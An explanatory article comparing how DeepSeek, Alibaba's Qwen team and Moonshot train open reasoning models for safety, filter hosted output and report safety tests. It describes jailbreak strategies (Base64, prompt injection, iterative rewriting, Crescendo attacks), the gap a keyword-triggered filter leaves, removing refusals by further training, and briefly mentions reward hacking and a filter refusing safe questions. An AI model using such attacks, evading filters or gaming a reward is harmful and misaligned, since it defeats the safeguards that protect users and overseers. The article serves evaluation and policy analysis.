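# Why open reasoning-model developers invest unevenly in safety training and reporting

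## What do safety training and safety reporting consist of for an open reasoning model?

An open-weight model is a language model whose weights, the numbers it learned in training, are available for anyone to download. Anyone with enough computing power can then run and modify the model. Developers rarely publish the training data as well, so "open-weight" implies less access than "open source". A reasoning model is a language model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Developers usually train models to do this through reinforcement learning, a process of trial and reward, on problems with checkable answers. The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model, in January 2025, and other developers in China and the United States have released their own. These developers differ widely in how much they do to stop their models from helping with harmful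 requests, and in how much of that work they describe publicly.

### What a developer gives up by releasing weights

A developer that runs a model only on its own servers can change it at any time. When it launched V4.1-Flash, DeepSeek (2026) retired the older V4-Flash from its service and announced that from 14 September it would send all V4-Pro requests to the new model. It did this for price and performance, but a developer could replace a model with a dangerous flaw in the same way. Such a replacement does not affect copies on other people's machines. According to the Chinese version of the launch notice, DeepSeek opened the V4 weights when the preview of that series went live (DeepSeek, 2026), and a copy from that day still behaves as it did then. A developer can release a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it, and a person who wants the flaw will keep the old file.

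Open models are easier to download than to run. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Its file is about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 terabytes after heavy compression, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, which is more than any home computer can handle. Alibaba's much smaller Qwen4-35B-A3B runs on a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory, according to the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報's *阿里千問Qwen4首款開放權重模型登場！支援百萬Token、24GB顯卡也能跑* (2026). But a model's size offers less protection than it seems to, because other companies run open models on their own hardware and sell access. Some have at times charged less for DeepSeek's models than DeepSeek itself does, as Tom's Hardware noted in *Deepseek's latest AI model is smarter than ever*.

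Some developers offer a model on their own service before releasing its weights, which gives them a little longer to alter or withdraw it. Moonshot put K3.1 Pro on its own service on 23 October 2026 and released the weights twelve days later, on 4 November, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*.

Five developers show the range of practice: Alibaba's Qwen team, Moonshot, DeepSeek, Microsoft and OpenAI.

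| Developer | Country | Main open-weight releases |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba (Qwen team) | China | Qwen3, April 2025; Qwen4-35B-A3B, 4 December 2026 |
| Moonshot | China | Kimi K2, July 2025; Kimi K2 Thinking, November 2025; Kimi K3.1 Pro, 4 November 2026 |
| DeepSeek | China | R1, January 2025; V4.1-Flash, 10 September 2026, with an update on 17 October 2026 |
| Microsoft | United States | Phi-4-reasoning, April 2025 |
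| OpenAI | United States | gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, August 2025 |

Developers decide whether to release weights for each model, and one company may release some and withhold others within a few weeks. Alibaba withheld the weights of Qwen4-Max in November 2026 (Qatar Day, *Alibaba Launches New Qwen4-Max AI Model with Advanced Coding Capabilities*, 2026), then released those of the smaller Qwen4-35B-A3B (TechNode, *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context*, 2026). OpenAI strongly favours closed models, and it announced no downloadable weights in its release list entries from 22 September to 4 November 2026.

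### How DeepSeek trained R1

Safety training changes a model's weights so that the model declines harmful requests or handles them safely. Where it can happen depends on the order in which a developer builds the model. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) sets out that order for R1. It is the model's technical report, the developer's own paper on how it built the model and how the model scored.

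Developers start with a base model, a network trained to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across an enormous body of text. R1 started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) explains that a base model continues text in the style of its training data and does not yet follow instructions, and that this training reinforces every token equally, whatever its quality. Harmful text therefore counts as much as any other unless the developer removes it first.

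The earliest form of safety work is removing data on a dangerous subject from the model's training. This makes the model less able to help with that subject, while later stages train it to refuse. Moonshot removed cybersecurity data from the training of K3.1 Pro, though probably at a later stage, since K3.1 Pro is the earlier Kimi K3 with a large round of reinforcement learning added. Metro Libre reports that the final model still solved 81% of the problems on a cybersecurity test called xdev-bench-hard, compared with 90.5% for a version without the restriction.

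DeepSeek's next step was supervised fine-tuning, in which the developer trains the model to reproduce good answers to example questions. DeepSeek used only a few thousand conversational examples, mainly to make R1's reasoning readable. A developer can add safety data at this step simply by including harmful requests paired with refusals.

Then came reinforcement learning with rule-checked rewards, the stage that makes a reasoning model. R1 wrote 16 answers to each question, and a program scored them. For mathematics the program compared the final answer with the known one; for code it ran the answer against test cases. The training method, GRPO, then turned each answer's reward r into an "advantage" A by comparing it with the other answers in its group:

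$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right and receive a reward of 1, and the other 12 receive 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. DeepSeek also rewarded R1 for keeping its reasoning in one language, accepting slightly worse performance to make the reasoning more readable.

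This stage includes almost no safety training, because a program can check a sum but no comparable rule can determine whether a reply to a medical or chemical question is safe. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, an experimental counterpart to R1, without the fine-tuning, rewarding only correct answers and correct formatting. The model's score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics contest, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Nothing in that process rewarded safe behaviour, and DeepSeek released R1-Zero's weights together with R1's.

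DeepSeek added a second round of fine-tuning for R1 itself. It had the model generate many answers, kept the good ones, and mixed them with material that has little to do with reasoning, such as writing tasks. Some of this material came from the training data for its earlier chat model, DeepSeek-V3. Refusals can easily be included at this stage as another kind of non-reasoning example.

The last stage was reinforcement learning again, now with rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness as well as for correct answers. Since no rule can score either quality, DeepSeek trained two reward models, which are networks that score answers. It trained the helpfulness model on 66,000 pairs of answers, using DeepSeek-V3 to pick the better answer in each pair. For the safety model, it collected 106,000 prompts with model-written answers and labelled each answer safe or unsafe under a set of guidelines. Each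 general request came from only one of these datasets, so its answer received either a helpfulness score or a safety score. The helpfulness score covered only the final summary, while the safety score also covered the chain of reasoning. This matters for an open model because anyone who runs the weights can read the chain.

DeepSeek used these two rewards only for the last 400 of the stage's 1,700 steps. Guo and colleagues explain that with more steps the model may start reward hacking, that is, finding answers that score well with the reward model without being any better. If DeepSeek kept the earlier setting of 32 questions a step, those 400 steps covered about 12,800 questions, shared among mathematics, code, helpfulness and safety. Step counts are a poor guide to effect, and even a stage much shorter than R1-Zero's 10,400 steps can evidently change a model's manner a good deal. Over this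 final stage, R1's score on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of how well people would like a model's answers, rose from 62.1 to 87.6. DeepSeek therefore had a commercial reason to run the stage whether or not it cared about safety, and the safety reward was an addition to it.

### The weights, the hosted filter and the published tests

A developer can also put safety effort into a hosted filter, which checks questions and answers on the developer's own service and does not come with the downloaded weights. The filter may block a question before it reaches the model or withdraw an answer before it reaches the user. DeepSeek calls its filter a risk control system, and Guo and colleagues rate R1 as moderately safe alone and considerably safer with the filter. Someone who runs R1 on a rented server gets the model alone, while a customer of another hosting company also gets whatever filter that company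 runs, if any.

Safety reporting is what a developer publishes about its safety training, its tests and their results. It may appear in a section of the technical report or in a separate model card or system card, which focuses on use and risk.

A developer's effort on safety training, filters or reporting implies little about its effort on the other two, because each addresses a different concern. A company that worries mainly about what its app might show users will find a filter attractive because it can add one after training, change it at any time, and lose nothing on capability tests run on the model alone. Safety training carries over to every copy of the model, but the developer has to finish it before release. Reporting takes staff time and a willingness to publish unflattering results, and it doesn't itself change the model. DeepSeek trained R1 with a safety reward, released it,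 and published its safety test results eight months later. A developer could just as well publish long and careful tests of a model that it barely trained for safety, perhaps because the tests found the model too weak to do much damage.

Vague statements make it hard to tell which kind of safety work a developer has done. When Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max, it said it had strengthened the safety and security measures in its latest models, according to Qatar Day. Readers can't tell from this whether the company changed the weights, the filter or both.

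### Content-safety tests, frontier-risk evaluations and jailbreaks

Published tests fall into two groups. Content-safety tests check whether a model produces hateful, illegal, private or otherwise harmful text. A typical item is a request for a demeaning joke about an ethnic group, and a judge, often another language model, marks the reply safe or unsafe. Frontier-risk evaluations check whether a model could materially help with severe harm, such as a biological weapon or a major cyberattack. In a typical item, the model is asked to break into software that has a security hole, inside a sealed test environment, and the grader checks whether the break-in worked.

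The joke item measures a model's willingness, while the break-in item measures its ability. A model that refuses everything gets a perfect mark for content safety, but in a frontier-risk evaluation its refusals hide the ability that the evaluator is trying to measure. A good result in one family therefore can't replace a result in the other. For example, a developer can run thousands of content-safety prompts and still not know whether its model could help somebody attack a power grid. OpenAI tested gpt-oss for misuse in cybersecurity and biology before release, as The Vanguard reported in *OpenAI GPT OSS Open Model Release Marks Major Shift*.

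Ability scores are also awkward because the same number can be an advertisement or a warning. Moonshot's results for K3.1 Pro, which IT之家 reprinted, list cybersecurity after coding and reasoning like any other skill. K3.1 Pro scored 74.7 on ExploitBench, against 100 for OpenAI's closed GPT-6 Astra. On xdev-bench-hard, Moonshot's internal test, K3.1 Pro scored 81 after Moonshot had removed the cybersecurity data, while the October update of DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash scored 85.7. Going by that one test, Moonshot held its model below the level of an open model already available, so the restriction probably kept little out of an attacker's reach, though it did avoid adding a stronger tool.

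A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model answer a request that its developer trained it to refuse. Many jailbreaks disguise the request, as part of a story or role-play, for example. Content-safety tests are more informative when the tester tries the same harmful requests both plainly and inside jailbreaks, because a model may reliably refuse the plain version but answer the disguised one. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that jailbreaks work on R1, and add that R1's stronger reasoning can make a harmful plan more workable than a weaker model would.

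On a hosted service, the developer can watch for new jailbreaks and block them with a filter. A downloaded copy stays vulnerable to every jailbreak that worked on the day of release and to any that people discover afterwards. Its owner may not need a jailbreak, since further training can remove the model's refusals.

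## What do the Qwen and Moonshot reports say about safety?

Alibaba's Qwen team published its Qwen3 technical report in May 2025, and Moonshot published its Kimi K2 report two months later. Moonshot's report includes a test of how Kimi K2 and three rival models, including Qwen3, handle harmful requests. Qwen3 had the best overall results of the four, although the main text of Alibaba's report contains no such test.

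### Safety in the Qwen3 report

The main text of the Qwen team's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) mentions safety once, when describing the training data. The team trained Qwen3 on about 36 trillion tokens of text and built a system that labelled more than 30 trillion tokens by educational value, field, domain and safety. It used the labels to filter the text and choose the mixture. But the team doesn't define unsafe text or report how much it removed, if any, so the safety label's effect on the training data could have been large or almost nil.

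The two largest models then went through four more stages of training. In the first, the team fine-tuned them on worked solutions to problems in mathematics, code, logic and science. It discarded solutions with any of six faults, including wrong answers, heavy repetition, obvious guesswork and sudden changes of language. Unsafe content was not one of the six, which is unsurprising for mathematics problems. The second stage was reinforcement learning on 3,995 problems with checkable answers, which raised the largest model's score on AIME 2024 from 70.1 to 85.1 in 170 steps. Like the same stage in DeepSeek's R1, it offered little opportunity for safety training.

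Safety training would fit more naturally into the last two stages. The third mixed reasoning examples with ordinary ones, so that users could switch the long reasoning off. The team's list of what the ordinary examples covered includes coding, mathematics, following instructions, other languages, creative writing, answering questions and role-play, but not refusing harmful requests. The fourth stage was reinforcement learning on more than 20 kinds of task, with five stated aims: following instructions, keeping to formats, matching human preferences (which the team defines as helpfulness, engagement and style), using tools, and handling specialised jobs such as answering from retrieved documents. Alibaba describes nothing comparable to the safety reward model that DeepSeek used at this point in R1's training.

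The model could still have learned to refuse harmful requests without any training labeled as safety training. The team trained a reward model on human preference data for open-ended questions. If the people comparing answers preferred a refusal over instructions for making a bomb, the reward model would have learned to reward refusals.

The Qwen team skipped most of this for the six smaller Qwen3 models, which have 0.6 to 30 billion parameters. Instead, it trained them to imitate the larger ones, first by copying their answers and then by matching the probabilities the larger models gave each token. A small model trained this way will pick up its teacher's refusals most reliably if the training prompts include requests that the teacher refuses. The team doesn't mention whether its prompts included such requests. These models are also the easiest to run on ordinary hardware.

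Alibaba scored its largest model on 23 benchmarks, none of which tests content safety. Five are listed under "alignment", which in AI safety usually means making a model act as people intend, including avoiding harm. Alibaba's five alignment benchmarks test following instructions, pleasing users in general conversation, and writing. The main text has no frontier-risk evaluation either.

### Qwen3Guard, a separate filter

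Alibaba did publish another kind of safety work in October 2025. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a family of filter models that classify text as safe or unsafe. They come in three sizes (0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters) and two versions.

The generative version reads a whole prompt or a whole answer and writes out a verdict. According to *SalamahBench* (2026), a safety test for Arabic language models that used the 8-billion-parameter version, the verdict contains a label (safe, controversial or unsafe), a category of harm such as violent acts, and, for answers, whether the model refused. Whoever runs the filter can choose strict mode, which treats controversial text as unsafe, or loose mode, which treats it as safe. A children's education company and a news archive could reasonably choose different modes.

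The streaming version of Alibaba's Qwen3Guard filter labels each token of an answer as safe, controversial or unsafe while the model writes it. This is useful with reasoning models, which can write thousands of tokens of reasoning, because a filter that waits for the end lets the user read everything first. Judging every token separately would produce many false alarms, so the filter flags an answer only when two tokens in a row look unsafe or controversial. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* reports that the streaming version scored only marginally lower than the generative version on F1, which combines how much harmful text a filter catches with how often its alarms are correct.

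Qwen3Guard filters harmful text without changing Qwen3's weights. It does the same job as a hosted filter, but outsiders can run it too. A company that offers Qwen3 to its customers can put Qwen3Guard in front of it and get protection that it would otherwise have to build. A person who wants harmful answers from a private copy of Qwen3 will leave the filter off. Alibaba's scores for Qwen3Guard rate only the filter, so they don't show how often Qwen3 itself produces harmful text. Developers can also use this kind of classifier in safety training to score a model's answers, much as DeepSeek's safety reward model did for R1.

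### How Moonshot tested Kimi K2

Moonshot gave just under two of the twenty main-text pages in *Kimi K2* (2025) to what it calls a red-teaming evaluation, a test in which the tester plays the attacker. The company used Promptfoo, a tool that writes adversarial prompts automatically. A Promptfoo "plugin" writes requests about one kind of harm, and a "strategy" determines how to disguise them. Moonshot chose 47 plugins and sorted them into five categories.

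| Category | Plugins | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 9 | Hate speech, self-harm, sexual content |
| Criminal | 11 | Chemical and biological weapons, cybercrime, copyright violations |
| Misinformation | 11 | False claims, political opinions, endorsing a competitor |
| Privacy | 5 | Revealing personal data directly or from a database |
| Security | 11 | Malicious code, revealing hidden instructions |

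The categories mix very different levels of danger. They range from recommending a rival company's product, which embarrasses the chatbot's owner, to explaining how to make a nerve agent, which could get people killed. Within the criminal category, help with copying a film counts as much as help with a weapon.

Moonshot's results cover five strategies. The basic strategy states the request plainly. Base64 encodes it as a string of letters and digits. Prompt injection adds instructions meant to override the model's own. In an iterative jailbreak, an attacking model rewrites the prompt until it works. In a Crescendo attack, the conversation starts innocently and escalates over several turns. For each combination of plugin and strategy, Moonshot generated three prompts in English and, where the plugin allowed it, three in Chinese.

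Moonshot tested Kimi K2-Instruct, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B-A22B on these prompts. People reviewed the answers in several rounds, with one reviewer assigned to each test set. This keeps the marking consistent, but a lenient reviewer can shift the results for a whole set. Moonshot acknowledges that some subjectivity remains.

The models are harder to compare because they don't all reason before answering. K2-Instruct and DeepSeek-V3 answer without a long chain of reasoning, so they are not reasoning models in the sense used here. R1 always reasons first, and Qwen3 can do either. Moonshot says it ran every model in its capability tests without long reasoning and capped most answers at 8,192 tokens, but the safety section gives no such settings. Readers therefore can't tell which mode Qwen3 was in, or whether the reviewers marked R1's chain of reasoning as well as its final answer.

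### What the results show

A pass means the model handled the request safely. Moonshot published 25 rows of pass rates, one for each pairing of category and strategy. The table below condenses them, with a mean that weights every row equally.

| Model | Rows led or tied, of 25 | Mean pass rate | Criminal requests passed under iterative jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 12 | 89% | 35 of 66 |
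| Kimi K2-Instruct | 9 | 84% | 38 of 66 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7 | 81% | 14 of 66 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 7 | 81% | 17 of 66 |

The totals add up to more than 25 because of ties, including two privacy rows in which all four models scored 100%. Qwen3 leads outright in seven rows and Kimi in six. In its commentary, Moonshot highlights one of Kimi's best rows, harmful requests under iterative jailbreak, where Kimi passed 92% and Qwen3 75%, but doesn't mention Qwen3's overall lead. Still, the company published every row, including several in which Kimi came last, which suggests it wasn't interested only in advertising.

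Many of the gaps are too small to mean anything. Take criminal requests under iterative jailbreak, where Kimi scored 57.57% and Qwen3 53.03%. The criminal category has 11 plugins, and six prompts for each make 66 tests, so Kimi passed 38 and Qwen3 passed 35. Three answers separate them. The standard error, which measures how far a score would typically move if Moonshot repeated the test with fresh prompts, is for Kimi

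$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.576 \times 0.424}{66}} \approx 0.061$$

or about 6 points. Qwen3's is about the same, and the standard error of the difference between them is about 8.6 points. The observed gap of 4.5 points is roughly half of that, so it is noise. DeepSeek-R1 passed only 17 of the 66, or 25.76%. Its gap to Kimi is 32 points, nearly four times the standard error of that difference, and chance is a poor explanation for it. The true margins are probably somewhat wider than these, because six prompts on the same subject are not fully independent of each other.

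Adding the Crescendo attacks brings the total to 132 criminal requests under the two most effective strategies. Kimi passed 75 of them, Qwen3 74, R1 45 and DeepSeek-V3 35. On this measure, Kimi and Qwen3 did about equally well and much better than DeepSeek's models, but both failed more than 40% of the time.

The results on plain requests don't show this. The percentages in that row imply 264 tests for the criminal category, four times the usual number. Kimi passed all of them, DeepSeek-V3 failed one, Qwen3 failed two and R1 failed twelve. A developer that tested only plain requests could truthfully report a pass rate above 95% for any of these models.

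High scores under Base64 can also be misleading, because a model that can't decode the request will give a harmless answer and pass. Moonshot concludes that the encoding had little effect on the models' robustness. For its more elaborate attacks, however, it notes a similar problem, which is that a prompt can lose its harmful meaning after several rounds of rewriting.

At least part of Qwen3's lead is real. The lead is largest in the security category, where Qwen3 averaged 87% and Kimi 72%. Under iterative jailbreak, Qwen3 had 32 passes out of 41 (78%) and Kimi had 18 (44%), a gap more than three times its standard error.

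Alibaba's report describes no refusal training, yet Qwen3 refuses about as well as any of its open rivals. It passed the test on 262 of 264 criminal requests. A base model that only continues text would not do that, so a later stage of training must have taught Qwen3 to refuse. Alibaba may have done safety training and left it out of the report, or the refusals may have come from the preference data or from older Qwen models, which supplied some of the training material. The test results are more believable because they come from a competitor with no reason to favor Qwen3. However, they cover only content safety, and many rows are based on a few dozen prompts.

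### How Moonshot trained K2 for safety, and what it didn't test

The safety section of *Kimi K2* doesn't explain how Moonshot trained the model to refuse, but a short passage in the training chapter partly does. Staff wrote seed prompts about common risks such as violence, fraud and discrimination. An attack model turned these into jailbreaks, using role-play, stories and academic language. A target model answered, and a judge model applied a written rubric to determine whether the attack had worked. Moonshot describes this among its reinforcement learning tasks with checkable rewards, so the judge's yes-or-no verdict presumably served as the reward. Using a judge model is one way to score safety when no simple rule can recognise a safe answer.

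Moonshot also trained K2 by having it compare pairs of its own answers against written criteria and rewarding it according to the results. The company lists safety among the qualities this method was meant to improve, along with helpfulness, creativity, depth of reasoning and accuracy.

Moonshot's outline gives no quantities, omitting the number of seed prompts and jailbreaks, their share of training, and K2's pass rates before and after. DeepSeek gives more detail about R1's training, reporting 106,000 safety prompts and 400 steps.

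Moonshot's test results hint that K2 learned to resist rewritten prompts mainly on the subjects covered in its safety training. The attack model used in training worked much like the iterative jailbreak in the test, since both repeatedly rewrite a prompt to get past the model's refusals. Against the iterative jailbreak, K2 had the highest score of the four models for harmful and for criminal requests, the categories closest to the violence, fraud and discrimination covered in training. It came third for misinformation, tied for last for security, and came last for privacy, with 77% against DeepSeek-V3's 100%. These results don't contradict Moonshot's statement that it didn't optimise K2 for particular test scenarios.

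Moonshot also released the weights of K2-Base, the trillion-parameter model before fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. All the safety training that Moonshot describes came after that stage, and its red-teaming covered only K2-Instruct. Someone who wants a K2 without refusals can therefore start from K2-Base instead of removing them from K2-Instruct. Alibaba did not release the base version of its largest Qwen3, as *Kimi K2* notes when explaining why it compared K2-Base with an older Qwen model. Whatever Alibaba's motive, this made an unrestrained version of its best model harder to obtain.

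The main text of Moonshot's report contains no frontier-risk evaluation. The chemical and biological weapons plugin uses six prompts per strategy to test whether K2 refuses, so it can't measure how much K2 would help someone who got past the refusals.

More surprisingly, Moonshot's safety test leaves out tool use and treats K2 as a chatbot, although the company built it to act as an agent, a model that carries out tasks by operating software. Moonshot used more than 3,000 real tools and 20,000 synthetic ones to create the training examples, and subtitled the report "Open Agentic Intelligence". It remarks that plugins involving the misuse of tools "may have limited relevance" for "base LLMs" and suit agent models better, which makes them relevant to K2.

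*K2-Horizon* (2026), which introduces a family of open models unconnected with Moonshot despite the name, reports a fuller safety test than Moonshot's. Its developers gave each model 88 safety tasks and scored 16,458 answers per model. Moonshot's stated design allows at most 1,410 prompts per model (47 plugins, five strategies and six prompts each), although the rows for plain requests evidently used more. The K2-Horizon developers also ran 311 agent tasks in sealed environments, where the model could use a browser, write code and handle files. Some tasks were openly malicious, some hid hostile instructions in material that the model would read while working, and some were harmless, to check that the model remained useful. The comparison is a little unfair to Moonshot, which published sixteen months earlier, when fewer open models could act as agents.

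### Later Qwen and Kimi models

K2-Instruct's results are a poor guide to K2 Thinking, the reasoning model that Moonshot released in November 2025. Moonshot's own table includes DeepSeek's chat model V3 and reasoning model R1, which share a base model but scored very differently. Under prompt injection, V3 passed 98% of the security tests and R1 only 66%. Under Crescendo attacks, R1 passed 89% of the misinformation tests and V3 only 56%. DeepSeek also fine-tuned the two models differently, so reasoning is not the only difference between them. But a chat model's refusals evidently don't carry over unchanged to a reasoning model from the same base.

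Moonshot then released K2.5, followed by K3, which it launched on 16 July 2026 with the weights due by 27 July. The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested K3's cyber abilities and published the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Moonshot has since published the weights and a technical report, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. For K3.1 Pro, it also removed cybersecurity data from the training, which is a different kind of measure from the jailbreak practice it described for K2.

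Alibaba's later documentation is spread more widely. The model card for the 9-billion-parameter version cites a blog post as the official source for Qwen3.5, according to the reference list of *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026). Qwen3.5-Omni, which also handles sound and images, has its own report, the *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2026). By November 2026 outside researchers were testing another open model, Qwen3.8-27B, in *S1Arena-MM* (2026), and Qwen4-35B-A3B followed in December. Alibaba publishes blog posts, model cards, technical reports and a separate family of filters, so a missing safety section in one document is weak evidence about what Alibaba did about safety. A company deciding whether to build on a Qwen model has to check several documents or test the model itself.

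## Why did DeepSeek publish a safety report eight months after releasing R1?

DeepSeek published two versions of its paper on R1. The first, a preprint released with the model in January 2025, contains no safety tests. The second appeared in the journal *Nature* on 17 September 2025, and its supplement has about eleven pages on safety. Peer review is the most likely reason for the difference, because outside scientists review a paper before *Nature* accepts it and can ask for changes.

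### What DeepSeek added for Nature

The preprint of *DeepSeek-R1* has one short passage and one remark about safety. The passage, on the last round of reinforcement learning, gives neither the amount of safety data nor any measure of how well the training worked. DeepSeek doesn't include safety among its four subjects for future work, which are general skills (such as calling software functions), mixed languages, sensitivity to the wording of prompts, and software engineering.

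On Chinese SimpleQA, a quiz of short factual questions, R1 scored 63.7 and the chat model DeepSeek-V3 scored 68.0. In the preprint, DeepSeek attributes R1's lower score mainly to safety training, which made it refuse certain questions, and estimates that R1 would otherwise have scored above 70. DeepSeek doesn't identify those questions, but a quiz about ordinary facts has little to do with weapons or hacking, so at least some of the refusals may have concerned politically sensitive subjects. DeepSeek repeats both scores in the *Nature* supplement but leaves out this explanation.

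The published version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), is much more specific. Only this version gives the figures of 106,000 safety prompts and 400 training steps. Its supplement also describes DeepSeek's hosted filter and reports tests of R1 with and without it.

DeepSeek added detail on safety and other subjects after comments from the referees, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. AI companies rarely submit their models to peer review, and one referee called the review a welcome precedent. Another, the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati, told Science News, in *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*, that DeepSeek had "basically showed its hand".

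The dates of the tests fit this account. DeepSeek compared R1 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, and took some benchmark scores from an independent website in April. So DeepSeek ran or collected at least part of the published comparison after releasing R1. It could still have tested R1 privately before then, since it built its in-house questions to monitor its models' safety.

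Peer review gave DeepSeek a reason to report more, because the referees could hold up the paper. But it came too late to change the model, whose weights people had already downloaded in January.

### How DeepSeek's hosted filter works

DeepSeek's filter checks each round of conversation after R1 answers. It first compares the user's question with a list of keywords common in safety and ethics cases. If a keyword matches, the system sends the question and R1's answer to DeepSeek-V3 in a fixed prompt. V3 writes a short analysis and lists by number any written standards that the answer breaks, or returns −1 if it breaks none. The system uses that verdict to decide whether to retract the exchange.

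The keyword check saves computing power because V3 reviews only the conversations that match. But if someone asks for something harmful without using any of the listed words, V3 does not review R1's answer, even if it is dangerous.

V3 judges R1's answers against eleven standards. The first covers jailbreaks and counts a harmful answer as a violation even if R1 attached a disclaimer. The second requires answers to comply with "relevant local policies, laws, and regulations". Several others address serious harm, including advice on weapons, drugs, controlled biochemicals, hacking and suicide.

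Some of the standards have more to do with public order or the company's own liability. They prohibit R1 from predicting an earthquake or stock market crash within the next six months, teaching people to get around network restrictions, or promising to ship a parcel. They also forbid made-up phone numbers and unverified tips on high-risk investments.

Under the local-policy standard, what the filter enforces depends on where it runs. For DeepSeek's service in China, the standard includes Chinese content rules, but a company in another country could keep the same wording and enforce different laws. DeepSeek recommends that other companies offering R1 to users build a similar filter and write their own standards.

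Other companies can copy much of DeepSeek's review system because DeepSeek published the full review prompt and V3's weights. The supplement doesn't include the keyword list, so they would have to write their own or pay to have V3 review every conversation.

### R1's answers to plain questions

For its main test, DeepSeek divided harmful content into 28 subcategories, wrote 20 questions in Chinese for each, and translated them into English, for a total of 1,120 questions. A version of OpenAI's GPT-4o labeled each reply as unsafe, safe (a relevant answer with suitable cautions) or a rejection. DeepSeek counts a rejection as worse than a safe answer because the user learns nothing about the risk. On a sample of replies, GPT-4o agreed with human judges more than 95% of the time.

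R1 gave unsafe answers to 25.2% of the questions without the filter and 8.5% with it. The table below breaks these results down by DeepSeek's four main categories. The last column gives the range for the four outside models tested: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B.

| Category | Questions | R1 alone, unsafe | R1 with filter, unsafe | Outside models, unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
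| Discrimination | 320 | 19.7% | 9.1% | 7.2–19.1% |
| Illegal and criminal behaviour | 440 | 28.9% | 6.6% | 12.3–22.5% |
| Harmful behaviour | 200 | 32.5% | 13.0% | 5.0–28.0% |
| Moral and ethical issues | 160 | 16.9% | 6.9% | 7.5–18.8% |

DeepSeek writes that R1 "performs exceptionally well" on illegal behaviour and on moral issues. This is true only of R1 with the filter. Without the filter, R1 gave unsafe answers to about 127 of the 440 questions about illegal behaviour, a higher rate than any of the four outside models. DeepSeek doesn't say which version it means, but its ordering of R1's strengths and weaknesses matches the filtered results. Someone who downloads R1 could easily think the sentence describes the model they have.

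An unsafe answer in this category isn't always dangerous. The subcategories include cults, gambling, pornography and reproductive health as well as violence and cybercrime, and DeepSeek doesn't publish separate results for each. Its test also seems stricter than Moonshot's, in which R1 failed only 12 of 264 plain criminal requests. The two companies used different questions and judges, but DeepSeek evidently didn't choose an easy test to make its own model look safer.

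In discussing the 1,120 questions, DeepSeek lists R1 without the filter among the "relatively unsafe" models, alongside GPT-4o. A few pages later, after the tests in other languages, it calls the safety of this open version moderate, based on its similarity to GPT-4o. The two models did have similar results on the in-house questions, where GPT-4o gave unsafe answers to 22.0%. But that version of GPT-4o dated from May 2024 and did worse on this test than any other outside model.

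DeepSeek also scored its rivals as complete services, with whatever filters their developers ran. The fair comparison is therefore with R1 plus its filter, which at 8.5% did about as well as o1 (9.0%) and slightly better than Claude (10.7%). R1 without its filter can't be compared fairly with closed models, because DeepSeek could not switch off OpenAI's or Anthropic's filters. Claude without any filters might do much worse than 10.7%.

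The closest comparison for R1 without its filter is Qwen2.5-72B, another open-weight model, which gave unsafe answers to 13.8% of the questions. DeepSeek's general statement about other companies' filters also covers Qwen, but its discussion of jailbreaks groups Qwen with open models that have no filter when run locally. If Qwen was tested without a filter, R1 gave unsafe answers nearly twice as often as an older open competitor.

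The filter improved R1's score by refusing more questions, including some that R1 had answered safely. R1's refusal rate rose from 5.6% to 27.3%, which is about 243 more refusals out of 1,120 questions. The number of unsafe answers fell by only about 187, so the other 56 or so refusals, roughly a quarter of the increase, replaced safe answers.

### Public benchmarks and other languages

DeepSeek also gives R1's results on six public safety benchmarks. With the filter, R1 averaged 95.0%, close to Claude's 94.6% and o1's 93.6%. The technology site tech360.tv quotes Fang Liang, an expert member of China's AI Industry Alliance, as saying the *Nature* paper gave more "granular" details of DeepSeek's testing.

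The average does not show R1's very poor result without the filter on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests. HarmBench is the only one of the six benchmarks for which DeepSeek gives separate scores with and without the filter. R1 scored 89.3% with it and 35.0% without it, while the outside models scored between 72.7% and 84.0%. Using the unfiltered score lowers R1's average to 85.9%, below every other model in the comparison.

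DeepSeek attributes R1's HarmBench result to copyright. For example, R1 doesn't refuse when asked for the lyrics of a Louis Armstrong song, and the judge marks the reply unsafe. Failing this way would be fairly harmless, but copyright is probably not the whole explanation. It is only one of HarmBench's four parts, and R1 failed 65% of the test. The filter also raised the score by 54 points, though none of its eleven standards explicitly covers copyright. The local-law standard might cover song lyrics, so DeepSeek could be partly right. The supplement doesn't include the breakdown of failures that would settle the matter.

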